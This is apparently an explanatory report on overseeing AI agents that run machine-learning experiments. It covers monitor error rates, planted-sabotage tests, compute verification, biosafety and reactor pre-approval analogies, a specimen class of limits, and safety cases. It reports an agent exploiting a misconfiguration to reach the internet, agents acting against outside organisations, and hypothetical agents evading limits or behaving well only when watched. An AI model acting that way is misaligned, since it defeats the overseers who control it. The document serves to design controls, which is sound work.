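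Frequent checks produce more false alarms. A meter with a 1% false-alarm rate per five-minute check produces almost three false alarms a day. Kimpson and colleagues instead combine a whole day's readings, which lowers the rate to 0.1% per run. That suits a training run that lasts for weeks, but a ten-hour experiment would end before the result arrived.

A second check on each alarm helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. If it has the same error rates and its errors are independent, 0.9 true alarms and one false alarm remain each day. But two language models may well misread the same passage of a transcript. If the second model wrongly confirms 20% of the first model's false alarms, reviewers still have to read 20 false alarms a day.

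Anthropic's transcript monitoring, described earlier, already filters its alarms in this way before any reach a person. This makes human review manageable, but the published numbers do not show how many real problems the automated review dismissed.

The laboratory can also match its response to the strength of the evidence. An alarm can automatically pause a run during a slower check, since pausing 100 runs out of 10,000 causes little disruption if their progress is saved. Shutting down an agent or revoking its access should require confirmation, unless the possible harm is severe enough to justify acting on many false alarms.

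These calculations are useful only if the laboratory knows its monitor's error rates. It can estimate the false alarm rate from ordinary runs that people have checked, but it may never have seen real sabotage from which to estimate how often the monitor misses it. Chan and colleagues suggest controlled experiments in which an AI system is told to subvert the research process and the company measures how often its oversight catches the attempt. If a monitor catches 95 of 100 planted violations, its true detection rate for violations of that kind is probably between 89% and 98%. Chan and colleagues caution that a model told to misbehave may act differently from one that does so unprompted.

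### Safety research or capabilities research?

It is even harder to tell whether a run is meant to make AI safer or more capable. Two teams could train the same model on the same data with the same code, one to find out whether the model can hide an ability from its testers and the other to sell a model with that ability. Every measurement during the two runs could be identical.

Many methods also serve both aims. Safety researchers provided much of the early interest in reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements guide a model's training, and it then became a standard step in making commercial chatbots. The weak-to-strong experiments described earlier address a safety problem, but a method that gets better results from poor labels is also useful for building a better product.

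The AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety and capabilities work. It adds that a regulator knows much less than the company about what a project is likely to produce. A laboratory supervising its own agents is in a somewhat better position, because its staff can read everything and ask follow-up questions. But if safety work gets faster approval, both agents and researchers have a reason to describe their work as safety research, and they can often do so without saying anything false.

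The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, reached a similar conclusion in its 2026 proposals for managing automated AI research. Its example is an agreement that permits reinforcement learning only when the aim is to improve a model's alignment (how well it acts as people intend). The institute says such a rule "may be impossible to verify in principle".

### Publishing instead of judging

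The AI Futures Project proposals that include the nine-month wait for research models also describe a rule that avoids judging a run's purpose. The rule would divide a company's compute according to what happens to the results. Under the suggested shares, a company with 100,000 GPUs would divide them as follows.

| Use | Share | GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Running models for outside customers | at least 70% | 70,000 |
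| Safety research that the company must publish | at least 25% | 25,000 |
| Anything else, including private capabilities research | about 5% | 5,000 |

The company would have to publish the code and results of any project in the middle row. Its competitors could then use any better training method it found on those GPUs without paying for the research, so it would have little reason to put capabilities research there. An auditor would therefore not need to decide whether a project in that row is really safety research.

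The group would start with a published share of about 5%, low enough to do little harm even if all of it went to capabilities. With advance approval, companies could keep some code secret, such as code that reveals a model's architecture. Researchers could ask outside auditors to allow further redactions. The auditors would see the full records and make sure that any progress on capabilities became public. If the arrangement produced safety research without too many gains in capability, the share would rise to 25%.

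The customer share needs separate rules. A company could arrange for a customer to generate training data with the company's models and then buy the data back. The AI Futures Project would therefore ban companies from buying AI-generated data from outside and from training on customers' data. Auditors would check that the declared outside use was genuine.

The main drawback of requiring companies to publish their code is that safety research may become less relevant. Companies may avoid using their best models and production methods in the experiments, even though the safety of those systems matters most. Allowing more secrecy would solve this but weaken the incentive against doing capabilities research. Full publication could also spread methods for defeating safeguards, so some safety results need to remain secret.

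Publishing work also doesn't stop it from advancing capabilities. In its own modelling, the AI Futures Project assumes that the 25% safety share would help capabilities as much as another 5% of compute used on them directly, doubling the effective capabilities share from 5% to 10%. The incentive may be weakest for methods that are useful only at large scale, because a company gives away little by publishing a method that no competitor has enough chips to use.

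As an alternative, the group suggests a private safety share. Auditors would verify that the work was safety research and estimate how much it could improve the company's main models. This would allow more realistic experiments, but auditors would have to make the judgement that publication was meant to avoid.

A laboratory could use the publication rule for one of its pre-approved classes. Agents could start any run within the usual limits, and the service that launches runs would automatically queue the code, settings and results for publication. People would have a fixed time to approve redactions, and the class would receive no further compute until the previous batch was published. Without a deadline, a company could delay publication for a year and keep most of its advantage.

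The publication rule would influence the company's choice of research, but it might have no effect on an agent trying to sabotage an experiment. Publishing the results of a dangerous run also doesn't make the run less dangerous. Publication can therefore replace a limit on what runs are for, but the class still needs limits on compute, starting weights and network access.

### What an outsider can verify

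A laboratory can inspect its agents' code, scheduler records and logs, and its main concern is that the agents may have tampered with them. An outside auditor must also consider whether the company is hiding something. Chan and colleagues note that companies would collect most of the proposed figures themselves and could understate how much they have automated because they fear government intervention.

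How much an auditor can learn about a run depends on their access. The AI Futures Project lists several levels: reading public documents, getting answers to a set of questions, having the same access as an employee, and being permanently embedded in the company. An auditor with an employee's access could pick a run at random and compare its plan, code and GPU-hours. The group thinks embedded auditors, backed by a government that can impose penalties, should be enough to enforce rules within one country. The Institute for Progress agrees that domestic enforcement may be feasible without new technology.

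Another state can't rely on the same courts and is unlikely to get the same access. The Institute for Progress describes four ways to check compute use in that situation, none of them mature.

One method is metering, with sensors like those in the power studies. Such a sensor could support a claim that a data centre is only running models, not training them, but it cannot identify the purpose of the work. Another method is to check whether copies of a model are exchanging information. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explains that copies do this during training, while separate batches of inference do not need to, but it warns that newer methods of distributed training may make the check ineffective. A monitor could also look for the sudden power spikes that occur when thousands of chips start together, but these are easy to smooth out at little cost.

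Chips could instead produce signed records of their own activity. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes how a developer could prove particular facts about a run without revealing its code or data. For a pre-approved class, the developer might prove that the run used only listed starting weights. This works only if whoever checks the records trusts the chip. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) explores timing and memory measurements for cases where neither the GPU nor the computer that controls it can be trusted.

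Spot checks work like tax audits. The inspecting side automatically reruns a small sample of jobs and compares the results with the records. If it reruns 1% of jobs at random, it has only a 1% chance of selecting one particular violation. For a project spread over many jobs, the chance of selecting at least one is:

1 − 0.99^(number of jobs)

That is 63% for 100 jobs and 95% for 300, so spot checks suit cases where a large project is split into many small runs. A matching result confirms that the declared code produced the declared output, but a reviewer may still not see how the runs fit together.

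The remaining method is an AI inspector that both sides trust. It would read confidential code and logs, report only whether the inspected side had kept the agreement, and then have its memory wiped. It is the only one of the four methods that could read the reasons for a run. But it could make the same mistakes as any other monitor that reads text, and the Institute for Progress warns that the inspected side could prepare material to manipulate it.

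By optimistic estimates, barely 50 people worldwide work on this kind of verification. The Institute for Progress wants the US government and industry to set up a consortium that would give researchers access to AI hardware, offer prizes and build a pilot data centre whose work outsiders can verify. A suitable test cluster might cost tens of millions of dollars. The institute suggests that prizes for workload classifiers should focus on resistance to tampering, because classification may be trivial when nobody is hiding anything.

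In the institute's most ambitious contest, each team would run real AI workloads on a small cluster under a mock agreement. Teams could win prizes for breaking the agreement without getting caught or for proving that another team had broken it. This would measure error rates against people who are trying to cheat, although the institute doubts that any contest could match the skill of a national intelligence service. Intelligence agencies would also still have to search for undeclared data centres, since a verification system can only check the places where it is installed.

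## How do biosafety and reactor rules pre-approve experiments?

Scientists in two older fields already start many hazardous experiments without asking a regulator first. American biologists who alter DNA follow guidelines from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Operators of research reactors, which produce neutrons for experiments rather than electricity, follow a Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) rule. Both systems rely largely on features that people can check before an experiment starts.

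### Six tiers for altered DNA

The NIH Guidelines cover recombinant and synthetic nucleic acids, meaning DNA or RNA that people have joined together or made artificially. An institution that receives NIH money for such research must have a biosafety committee and apply the Guidelines to all its work of this kind, whoever pays for it. NIH sorts experiments into six tiers in Section III of the current text, from April 2024.

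| Section | What must happen before the start | Example |
|---|---|---|
| III-A | The NIH director and the committee approve, after at least 15 days of public comment | Giving a microbe drug resistance that it is not known to acquire naturally, if this could make disease harder to control |
| III-B | An NIH office and the committee approve | Cloning genes for toxins that kill at under 100 nanograms per kilogram of body weight |
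| III-C | The committee approves, and the researcher gets all other required permissions | Transferring genes into people |
| III-D | The committee approves | Altering organisms that cause human disease |
| III-E | Nothing, but the researcher notifies the committee at the start | Creating genetically altered mice that need only basic containment |
| III-F | Nothing (exempt) | Handling DNA outside cells that nobody has modified to enter them |

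An experiment can match several tiers, so the guidelines include rules of precedence. Sections III-A, III-B and III-C override the others, while an exemption under III-F overrides III-D and III-E.

Section III-E comes closest to a pre-approved class. The researcher files a signed form when the experiment begins, and the committee reviews it afterwards. The form lists the source of the DNA, the inserted sequences, the host organism, the vector (which carries the DNA into the host), any foreign protein the host will make, and the containment conditions. NIH defines the start of an experiment as the moment the molecules enter a cell, organism or virus. A class for AI agents needs an equally exact starting point, and the launch of a run is the obvious choice.

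Much of the sorting depends on an organism's risk group. Group 1 organisms don't cause disease in healthy adults, while group 4 organisms are likely to cause serious or fatal disease that usually has no available treatment. The risk group also guides the choice of containment, from Biosafety Level 1 for ordinary laboratory practice to Level 4 for the strictest isolation.

### One experiment, several tiers

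Suppose a researcher wants to put half the genome of a human adenovirus, a group 2 virus that often causes colds, into a two-litre cell culture. The whole genome has about 36,000 DNA letters, so the fragment has about 18,000. NIH allows up to two-thirds of a viral genome under Section III-E, or about 24,000 letters here. The researcher must show that the cells contain no helper system, such as a second virus that supplies the functions the fragment lacks.

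| Change to the experiment | Tier | Approval needed before the start |
|---|---|---|
| None | III-E | none |
| The cells contain a helper system | III-D | committee |
| The culture grows to 12 litres (the limit is 10) | III-D | committee |
| The fragment goes into live mice | III-D | committee |
| The fragment goes into human volunteers | III-C | committee and other authorities |
| The researcher adds the gene for botulinum toxin | III-B | NIH and committee |

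The helper system moves the experiment up a tier even though the DNA is the same. A rule based only on the DNA fragment would not account for this, just as a limit on model weights does not account for what a new scaffold adds.

NIH also treats all viruses in one family as identical, which makes it harder to assemble most of a virus from pieces of its close relatives. NIH does not add together pieces from different families, so one construct may contain half the genome of each of two unrelated viruses and still qualify for III-E.

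### NIH may abolish the notice tier

NIH updates these limits as techniques change. NIH (2024) added requirements for gene drives, genetic elements that can spread through a population because more offspring inherit them than usual inheritance would predict. Experiments with organisms that carry a gene drive now need committee approval and at least Level 2 containment, whatever the culture volume.

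A draft policy in NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), released on 19 August, would replace the guidelines altogether. It would extend coverage to unmodified organisms that cause human disease and stop covering genetically modified plants. It would also remove the notice tier, so all research within its scope would need approval before it starts.

To keep this manageable, one committee member or a small group could approve lower-risk work, including work with genetically modified group 1 organisms and well-characterised cell lines. The current guidelines don't permit this, according to NIH's comparison of the two sets of rules (NIH, 2026). The reviewer would immediately notify the committee of each approval and could refer difficult cases to it. Approvals would last at most three years.

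The draft would change the default for unlisted experiments. Under the current guidelines, an experiment that matches none of the other tiers falls into III-E, so it can start with a notice. The draft would require the full committee to approve research that no other category covers before it starts. It also warns against assuming that an organism missing from the lists for groups 2 to 4 belongs in group 1. If nobody has published a risk group or minimum containment level for a new organism, NIH would have to approve the work.

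The comment period ended on 19 October 2026. NIH (2026) had planned to publish the final policy that autumn, but Harvard Medical School still listed it as a future change after 26 October. Institutions would have six months to prepare after publication.

The US government no longer relies mainly on lists of organisms to restrict the most dangerous biology research. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* reports that a policy dated 20 July 2026 bans federal funding for experiments that aim at, achieve or have a substantial risk of certain outcomes, such as making an organism spread more easily, if the result could seriously harm society. Institutions must now check all their life-science research against this definition. According to NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*, research identified as potentially banned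 remains paused until NIH issues its own requirements.

AI laboratories face the same choice between a checkable list and a predicted outcome when they define successor-scale models. Biology regulators use lists for routine work and predictions for the rare experiments that could be catastrophic.

### Reactivity limits for one experiment and for all of them

Reactivity measures how far a reactor is from a steady chain reaction: power is constant at zero reactivity, rises above it and falls below it. In symbols:

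reactivity = (k − 1) ÷ k

Here k is the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the previous generation. If k is 1.002, reactivity is about 0.002.

About 0.7% of the neutrons in a typical research reactor are released with a delay of up to about a minute after fission. While reactivity is below 0.007, the chain reaction cannot grow without these delayed neutrons, so power rises slowly enough for people and control systems to respond. Above 0.007, power can multiply within a fraction of a second. Engineers call a reactivity of 0.007 one dollar, so 0.002 is about 29 cents.

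An experiment's sample can change a reactor's reactivity by absorbing neutrons or reflecting them back into the fuel. If an absorbing sample falls out of the reactor, reactivity rises. A reactor's technical specifications, which are part of its licence, therefore limit the reactivity of each experiment and of all experiments together, and these limits differ between reactors.

Suppose a licence allows 50 cents of reactivity for any movable experiment and two dollars in total. The reactor holds five samples worth 40 cents each. A sixth such sample is within the limit for one experiment, but the operator must refuse it because the total would reach $2.40. The total limit guards against a single event, such as a broken support, that moves several samples at once.

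The total ignores plus and minus signs. A sample that adds 40 cents and one that removes 40 cents cancel out while both are in place, but they count as 80 cents because either could move without the other.

The operator can calculate a sample's reactivity in advance and then check it at very low power. After inserting the sample, the operator measures how far a calibrated control rod has to move to keep the power steady. This directly measures the limit variable, reactivity, before the experiment runs at full power.

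### What a reactor operator may decide alone

Numerical limits can't cover every hazard. A sealed capsule might change the reactor's reactivity by only 10 cents but still burst next to the fuel. Section 50.59 of the NRC's regulations deals with such cases. eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments* gives the text as of 9 July 2026, and the section was last amended in December 2024.

The rule starts from the safety analysis report, in which the operator describes the reactor and analyses possible accidents. An operator may carry out an experiment that the report does not describe if it requires no change to the technical specifications and meets none of eight criteria. The experiment needs a licence amendment first if it would do any of the following:

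- increase the frequency of a known accident more than minimally
- increase the likelihood that important safety equipment malfunctions more than minimally
- worsen the consequences of a known accident more than minimally
- worsen the consequences of such a malfunction more than minimally
- make a new type of accident possible
- make a malfunction with a new kind of result possible
- exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that holds in radioactive material
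- depart from the report's method of safety analysis

If the reactor's safety analysis report has no analysis of a bursting capsule, the experiment could create a new type of accident, so the operator must ask the NRC for approval even though the capsule's reactivity is low.

The operator judges these questions alone but must write down its reasons, keep the records of experiments for five years and send the NRC a summary at least every 24 months. Technical specifications usually also require the reactor's own review committee to approve each new experiment or class of experiments, so a scientist who wants to insert a sample doesn't make the decision.

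The wording "more than a minimal increase" dates from a 1999 revision. Before then, operators needed approval for anything that raised an "unreviewed safety question" (NRC, 1999). That test covered any possible increase in the probability of an accident, however small.

Under the current wording, operators compare each proposal with the updated report, which includes their own earlier changes, so small increases in risk can accumulate. If "minimal" meant 5%, ten successive changes could raise the frequency of an accident by 63% without any of them needing approval. The fixed limits in the technical specifications don't shift with each change. A laboratory should likewise compare each revised experiment class with the version that people first approved.

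### What a laboratory could borrow

Biologists begin with the risk group of the parent organism, and AI laboratories could similarly assign starting weights to risk groups. When an organism combines genes from several sources, NIH advises reviewers to first consider the highest risk group among them. A laboratory could apply the same rule to merged or distilled models. If an agent trained a small open model on a frontier model's outputs, the result would count as a frontier model until somebody had tested it.

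The ban on changing the method of analysis would also be useful. NRC rules make exceptions only if the adjusted method gives results that are at least as cautious or essentially the same, or if the operator switches to a method the NRC has approved for that use. An AI agent could bring a run inside its class by choosing a formula that gives a lower compute figure or a more lenient capability test. The class should therefore name the formula and the test, and only a person should be able to change them.

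Requiring notice when an experiment starts is easier to copy for AI agents, because the service that launches runs can file the notice automatically. A biosafety committee can read every form it receives, but AI agents could generate 10,000 notices a day, too many for people to read. The notices would mostly serve as a searchable record, and people would read a sample of them.

A laboratory should require prior approval for any automated AI experiment outside its written limits. NIH currently lets researchers start unlisted experiments by filing a notice. It can do this because it has spent nearly 50 years working out which experiments belong in the higher tiers, and nobody has a comparable list for automated AI research. The laboratory can relax the rule for cases that recur. NIH does so when it accepts that a proposed experiment is equivalent to one its director has already approved, sparing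 the researcher a second full review.

Limits on the total across experiments need more adaptation for AI research. A reactor's total counts only the experiments currently in place, so removing a sample makes room for another. An AI run leaves weights, data and methods behind, so a limit on total compute has to count finished runs too.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Reactor limits work well because physicists understand how reactivity affects power. They know why one dollar of reactivity is dangerous, and they can measure a sample's effect before it can do harm. A FLOP is just as easy to define, but researchers know of no amount of compute at which a model suddenly becomes dangerous. The small model and the fine-tune in the earlier examples used equal compute but need very different scrutiny. Small trial runs are also less informative than low-power reactor tests, because some training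 methods have much larger effects at scale.

Biology is a closer match, since its limits depend partly on judgement. NIH describes risk assessment as "ultimately a subjective process" and warns that a combination of sequences may be more dangerous than any of its sources. But biologists start with a lot of evidence. They assign risk groups according to the disease an organism causes in people, and they have worked with some harmless host organisms for decades. They can also explain why a virus that has lost a third of its genome is unlikely to spread without help. The EU's one-third rule for modified AI models has no similar explanation to support it.

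The closest AI equivalent of a well-known host is a small model trained from scratch on familiar data, because people have trained thousands of them without serious harm. The comparison therefore supports pre-approving those runs much more strongly than it supports pre-approving runs that start from frontier weights, which people have worked with for only a short time and where a mistake could be much worse.

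Both systems also rely on people who can be harmed or penalised if they break the rules. A biologist who files a false form may fall ill or lose funding, and a reactor operator can lose its licence. An AI agent faces no comparable penalty, and its own model may be the most hazardous thing in the experiment. A laboratory that adopts the eight NRC questions should have a person answer them when it approves the class, rather than let the agent answer them before each run.

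## What would a complete class look like, and how would it be reviewed?

A laboratory has to combine the separate limits into one document, because a run can satisfy most of them and still break one. The example below is invented and covers small language-model training runs. A laboratory that copied it would have to choose its own numbers. A GPU-hour here means an hour on one H100, with a fixed conversion rate for other chips.

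### A specimen class

Each limit has an enforcement point, which is a component outside the agent's control that can refuse or stop an action.

| Limit | Enforcement point | Response to a breach |
|---|---|---|
| One named agent model, with its current scaffold and tools | Service that issues keys | Refuse |
| 100 GPU-hours and eight GPUs per run | Job scheduler | Refuse a larger request; stop a run that reaches 100 |
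| 150 GPU-hours for a run plus its ancestors in the class | Job scheduler, using the compute ledger | Refuse to start, and escalate |
| 2,000 GPU-hours a day for all runs together | Job scheduler | Pause the queue until the next day |
| $200 per run for calls to other models | API gateway | Refuse further calls |
| Start only from random weights, two listed open models or a checkpoint made in the class | Storage service | Refuse |
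| No training of the agent's own weights or their descendants | Training service, using the lineage register | Refuse, and notify a person |
| Three listed datasets, and files made only from them | Storage service | Refuse |
| Downloads from five listed websites, and no uploads | Network gateway | Block the connection, pause the run and escalate |
| Weights, data and code stay inside the class until review | Storage service | Hold the outputs |
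| Approval ends after 90 days | Service that issues keys | Refuse new runs |

Refusing a run before launch wastes almost nothing. A pause saves the job's progress and frees its processors while somebody investigates. Stopping ends the job but keeps its last checkpoint. If the service holds the outputs, the job can finish, but nobody can use its results elsewhere. A laboratory should pick the least disruptive response that still prevents the harm. For example, it can pause the queue when the daily total is used up, because nobody has done anything wrong.

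It also has to decide how much to tell the agent. When Du and colleagues' RATION blocks a call for breaking a firm limit, it tells the agent which rule the call violated. This lets an honest agent change its plan, but it also shows an agent looking for gaps where the limits are. That matters little in the specimen, because the agent has already read the limits. A laboratory has more reason not to disclose what triggers its monitors.

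### Four proposals

Suppose the agents have used 1,500 of their 2,000 GPU-hours for the day. One of them then proposes the 83 GPU-hour training run from the earlier examples, which starts from random weights and uses a listed dataset. The agent's key is valid and the storage service recognises the data. The scheduler reserves 100 GPU-hours, starts the run on eight GPUs and files a notice, much as a biologist notifies a safety committee when a low-risk experiment begins. The run finishes a little over ten hours later, and the scheduler returns the unused 17 GPU-hours to the daily allowance.

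The next day, the agent proposes to train the finished model for another 83 GPU-hours. The new run is small enough on its own, but the ledger adds the 83 GPU-hours from the run that produced the model. The total of 166 exceeds the limit of 150, so the scheduler sends the proposal to a person. A continuation of 60 GPU-hours would have brought the total to only 143 and started at once. The reviewer decides whether this model should be trained further. Reviewers may often say yes, but if they approve nearly every such request, the limit is probably too low.

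Another agent proposes to fine-tune itself for ten hours on eight GPUs. It would train a small set of added parameters and leave the original ones unchanged, a common way to reduce the compute that fine-tuning needs. At $3 per GPU-hour, the job would cost $240, slightly less than the run from scratch. The training service finds the agent's model in the lineage register and refuses the run regardless of its cost. The class should state that training added parameters counts as training the model, or the agent could truthfully claim that it had not changed its weights. The agent can still submit the fine-tune for per-run sign-off.

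The fourth run passes every check and starts. Four hours later, its program tries to download a word list from a website that is not among the five. The gateway blocks the connection, and the scheduler saves a checkpoint and pauses the run. A person sees the address, the line of code and the agent's explanation, and can supply the file, tell the agent to continue without it, or stop the run.

Blocking the connection alone would have kept the run off the website. The specimen also pauses the run because the plan didn't mention the download, and an unplanned download could come from a careless line of code or from an instruction hidden in a software package. A laboratory that sees 50 careless lines a day might log a run's first request and pause the run only if it makes another.

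OpenAI is stricter with its largest models. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it considers training frontier models responsible only without live internet access, and it cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. The specimen could come close to this if the gateway served saved copies of the five websites.

### Who approves a class, and on what evidence?

Over 90 days, the specimen class could allow more than 2,000 runs of 83 GPU-hours each. Whoever signs it has seen none of these runs, so they need evidence about the class as a whole. Other hazardous industries, such as aviation and nuclear power, use a safety case for this purpose. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

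OpenAI wants to bring this practice to AI training. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, it proposes requiring developers to write structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these documents would be safety cases, which the company calls an "aspirational north star". It doubts that it can yet make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity.

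*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes OpenAI's procedure for reviewing training runs. A safety case covers how the team trains the model to behave well, contains it and monitors it. Another team member then looks for holes in the case, estimates the risk independently and writes a dissent, to which the training team has to respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Any of them can veto the run.

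OpenAI's guidelines would also make the leaders in charge of a run answer for its safety case in their performance reviews, according to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家. OpenAI was still implementing the guidelines when it published them, so they are better evidence of its intentions than of its practices.

Senior leaders have time to examine one large training run, but not every class of small ones, so the head of the research group and a safety reviewer from outside the group could each hold a veto over the specimen class. A class that let agents start from frontier weights would still go to the senior leaders. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi would spread vetoes to the board and technical staff rather than concentrate them at one level of management. This makes sense for a class, because the engineer who maintains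 the gateway may be the only person who knows that it leaks.

A laboratory can also easily adapt the dissent by asking its author to design the most harmful experiment that the class would admit. If that experiment is alarming, the class needs another limit. The main case for the specimen might look like this.

| Claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Models trained in the class are too weak to be dangerous | Tests of the strongest model that a skilled team can build within the limits | A better training method, or a stronger listed model |
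| The agent cannot get past the limits | A test script run on the exact configuration, and attempts by people and models to break out | A new agent model, a new tool or a newly discovered vulnerability |
| A faulty result cannot spread before review | A trial in which staff try to use a planted faulty dataset elsewhere | An unreviewed file found outside the class |
| Reviewers would notice serious misuse | The share of planted violations that they find | More runs than the reviewers can read |

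Some people who want AI development to slow down think safety cases are the wrong tool. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) criticises a plan that would require a company to convince outside auditors that a model is safe before deploying it. Westover argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling safety case for a model that is capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would have to rely on their judgement, under great pressure to let progress continue, and companies might carry on as before with a "stamp of approval". Checks on deployment would also miss other dangers, such as the theft of a new training method.

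The specimen avoids part of this objection, because its case rests on the trained models being too weak to be dangerous. A laboratory can test that claim by building the strongest model it can. But the agent that runs the experiments is a frontier model, so the claim that it cannot get past the limits is much closer to the kind of claim Westover thinks nobody can show to be true. A training method discovered with small models may also be worth stealing. The safety case is therefore much weaker evidence about the agent than about the experiments.

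### What should end an approval early?

A safety case applies to a specific context, so the approval should end when that context changes, even before its 90 days are up. The specimen names one agent model with one scaffold and one set of tools. If the laboratory upgrades the agent, the key service refuses the new version until people have approved it, while the old version may keep working. A new tool also needs approval before use, because it can let the agent act in ways that nobody tested.

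An incident calls for a faster response. OpenAI's guidelines require a prepared plan for pausing every affected run when a new problem, such as a security vulnerability, could invalidate the safety case, according to 卜. Under the same guidelines, an affected run pauses automatically if no one acknowledges a high-priority alert within the time allowed. This is the right default for agents that work at night, when nobody may be awake to respond.

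OpenAI has already withdrawn and restored a similar kind of approval. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company gave some staff access to a model trained for long tasks. The model's persistence gave it more chances to take unwanted actions, and it failed in ways that earlier tests had not covered. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it. The user can let the session continue if the alarm was false.

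Before restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the missed ones to be low severity. Replaying past failures is a sensible way to test new safeguards, but it covers only failures already noticed, so a laboratory that renews a class after an incident should also test the class's limits against new attacks.

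When OpenAI restricted its Astra work in August 2026, a significant number of workloads stayed paused until the company could move them to environments that met its strictest security standard, OpenAI said at the time. It gave priority to safety and alignment work. A class can similarly require that, after a new finding about a model's abilities, runs stay paused until the enforcement points meet the higher standard.

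OpenAI's pause in the autumn shows why outsiders should take part in a renewal. Singh reports in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* that the company halted training and evaluation of its most capable models after one of them exploited a misconfiguration and gained limited internet access. It resumed on 1 October with additional safeguards. Three weeks later, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. It would be better to have such a report before agents start work again.

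People may disagree about what counts as an incident. thezvi wants OpenAI to count any attempt at misbehaviour, even if a safeguard prevented it or the model gave up. Taken literally, that rule could suspend the specimen class every day, because agents will often propose runs that the scheduler has to refuse. A laboratory could instead count attempts to evade the limits but not open requests that are refused. An agent that openly proposed to fine-tune its own weights and was refused would not have caused an incident, but it would if it then copied the weights under another name and tried again, whether or not the second attempt succeeded.

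When the 90 days end normally, jobs under way can finish but no new ones start. Renewal should require new signatures, so that a forgotten class lapses. The approvers should see the refusals, the escalations and the reviewers' findings from the previous period. They should be wary if all three are empty, because that could mean nobody has been looking rather than that the limits work well.

### Reading a sample of the runs

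The class's limit of 2,000 GPU-hours a day does not determine how much asynchronous review is needed while the class is in force, because it allows either 24 runs of 83 GPU-hours or 200 runs of 10. If each run took half an hour to review, 200 runs would require 100 hours of review a day, and reviewers would have to choose a sample.

Suppose they read 5% of runs, chosen at random, and ten of all the runs in a period violate the class. By the formula for spot checks, the chance of reading at least one violation is:

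1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 40%

The table gives the same chance for other cases.

| Share of runs reviewed | One violation | Ten violations | 50 violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 92% |
| 10% | 10% | 65% | 99% |
| 25% | 25% | 94% | nearly 100% |

Like spot checks, random sampling is better at catching recurring faults than a single act of sabotage, and it can be slow. With a 5% sample, the first violation that reviewers read will on average be the twentieth to occur. The chance of catching at least one of ten violations is 40% if reviewers recognise every violation they read, but 22% if they miss half.

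The sampling service should choose runs only after they finish, so that an agent cannot behave well just in the runs that people will read. The logs must also be complete, and OpenAI's guidelines reportedly ask for records of agent activity that nobody can alter. Reviewers can add runs that look suspicious, such as those that used far more compute than the agent predicted. They should estimate how common violations are from the random sample alone, because suspicious runs are more likely to contain violations.

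Anthropic has committed to a similar check on training data. It plans to review a representative sample of the data and rewards used in later training of its production models, looking for serious conflicts with its constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave. The review covers problems that Claude can detect. A model can read far more than people can, so the sample can be large, but a larger sample will not reveal problems the model fails to recognise.

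### Holding outputs until review

Reviewers who sample runs find a problem after the run, when its results may already be in use. The specimen therefore keeps weights, data and code inside the class until somebody has reviewed them. Until then, agents can see their scores and continue with other permitted runs, but the storage service will not release the files to another project.

If reviewers check only a few runs from a batch and find no faults, they have almost no reason to trust the remaining runs enough to release them. Even if 44 runs in a batch of 100 had faults, a random sample of five would include none of them about one time in 20.

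A laboratory can get more from the same review effort by checking every result that somebody wants to use. Most experiments end in a number that nobody follows up, and their files can stay locked until the laboratory deletes them. If a researcher wants to use one run in a large model, a person reads that run and all its ancestors before the storage service releases anything. Reviewers can then use the random sample mainly to study how agents behave when their results do not matter to anyone.

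After review, the laboratory can reverse only some consequences of a bad run. It can delete a locked checkpoint, or retrain a model if the lineage register shows that the model learned from faulty data. According to IT之家, OpenAI's guidelines call for the same kind of tracing when a misaligned model has generated training data or graded other models.

A class has to prohibit in advance any action that could cause irreversible harm, however efficient later review may be. Nobody can recall a file that has left the network or make people forget how a dangerous method works, and a laboratory can't repair the damage from attacks on other organisations. Singh reports that OpenAI informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents. A hold on outputs doesn't prevent this damage, because it happens during the run. The specimen therefore allows faulty training code to run but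 blocks every upload.

A hold on files, like the ledger, does not stop an agent or a researcher from reusing a method that scored well in an unreviewed run. A laboratory could hide the scores until review, but the agent would then lose most of the benefit of working overnight.

### Is approval empty without understanding?

All these checks assume that the people who approve a class and release its results understand what they are approving. Bodkin and colleagues argue in their October 2026 paper that this assumption is becoming less true, and that "approval of AI-written output without comprehension is meaningless". They expect the volume of AI-written work to overwhelm human reviewers long before any single piece becomes too difficult for an expert to understand. They quote an OpenAI researcher who barely looks at raw code anymore, and cite an experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which developers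 who used AI to learn a new programming library understood it less well.

The objection applies both when a class is pre-approved and when a result is released. An approver may sign a list of limits without knowing how the scheduler counts a restarted run, and a researcher may later release a result without knowing how the agent obtained it. Neither failure would show up in a log, because the log would contain a valid signature.

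Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits, in which the people responsible for a piece of research explain it to independent auditors. They call each piece of research a contribution and define it by its purpose, so hundreds of agent runs can form one contribution. The person who directed the agents and accepted their results is accountable for the whole contribution.

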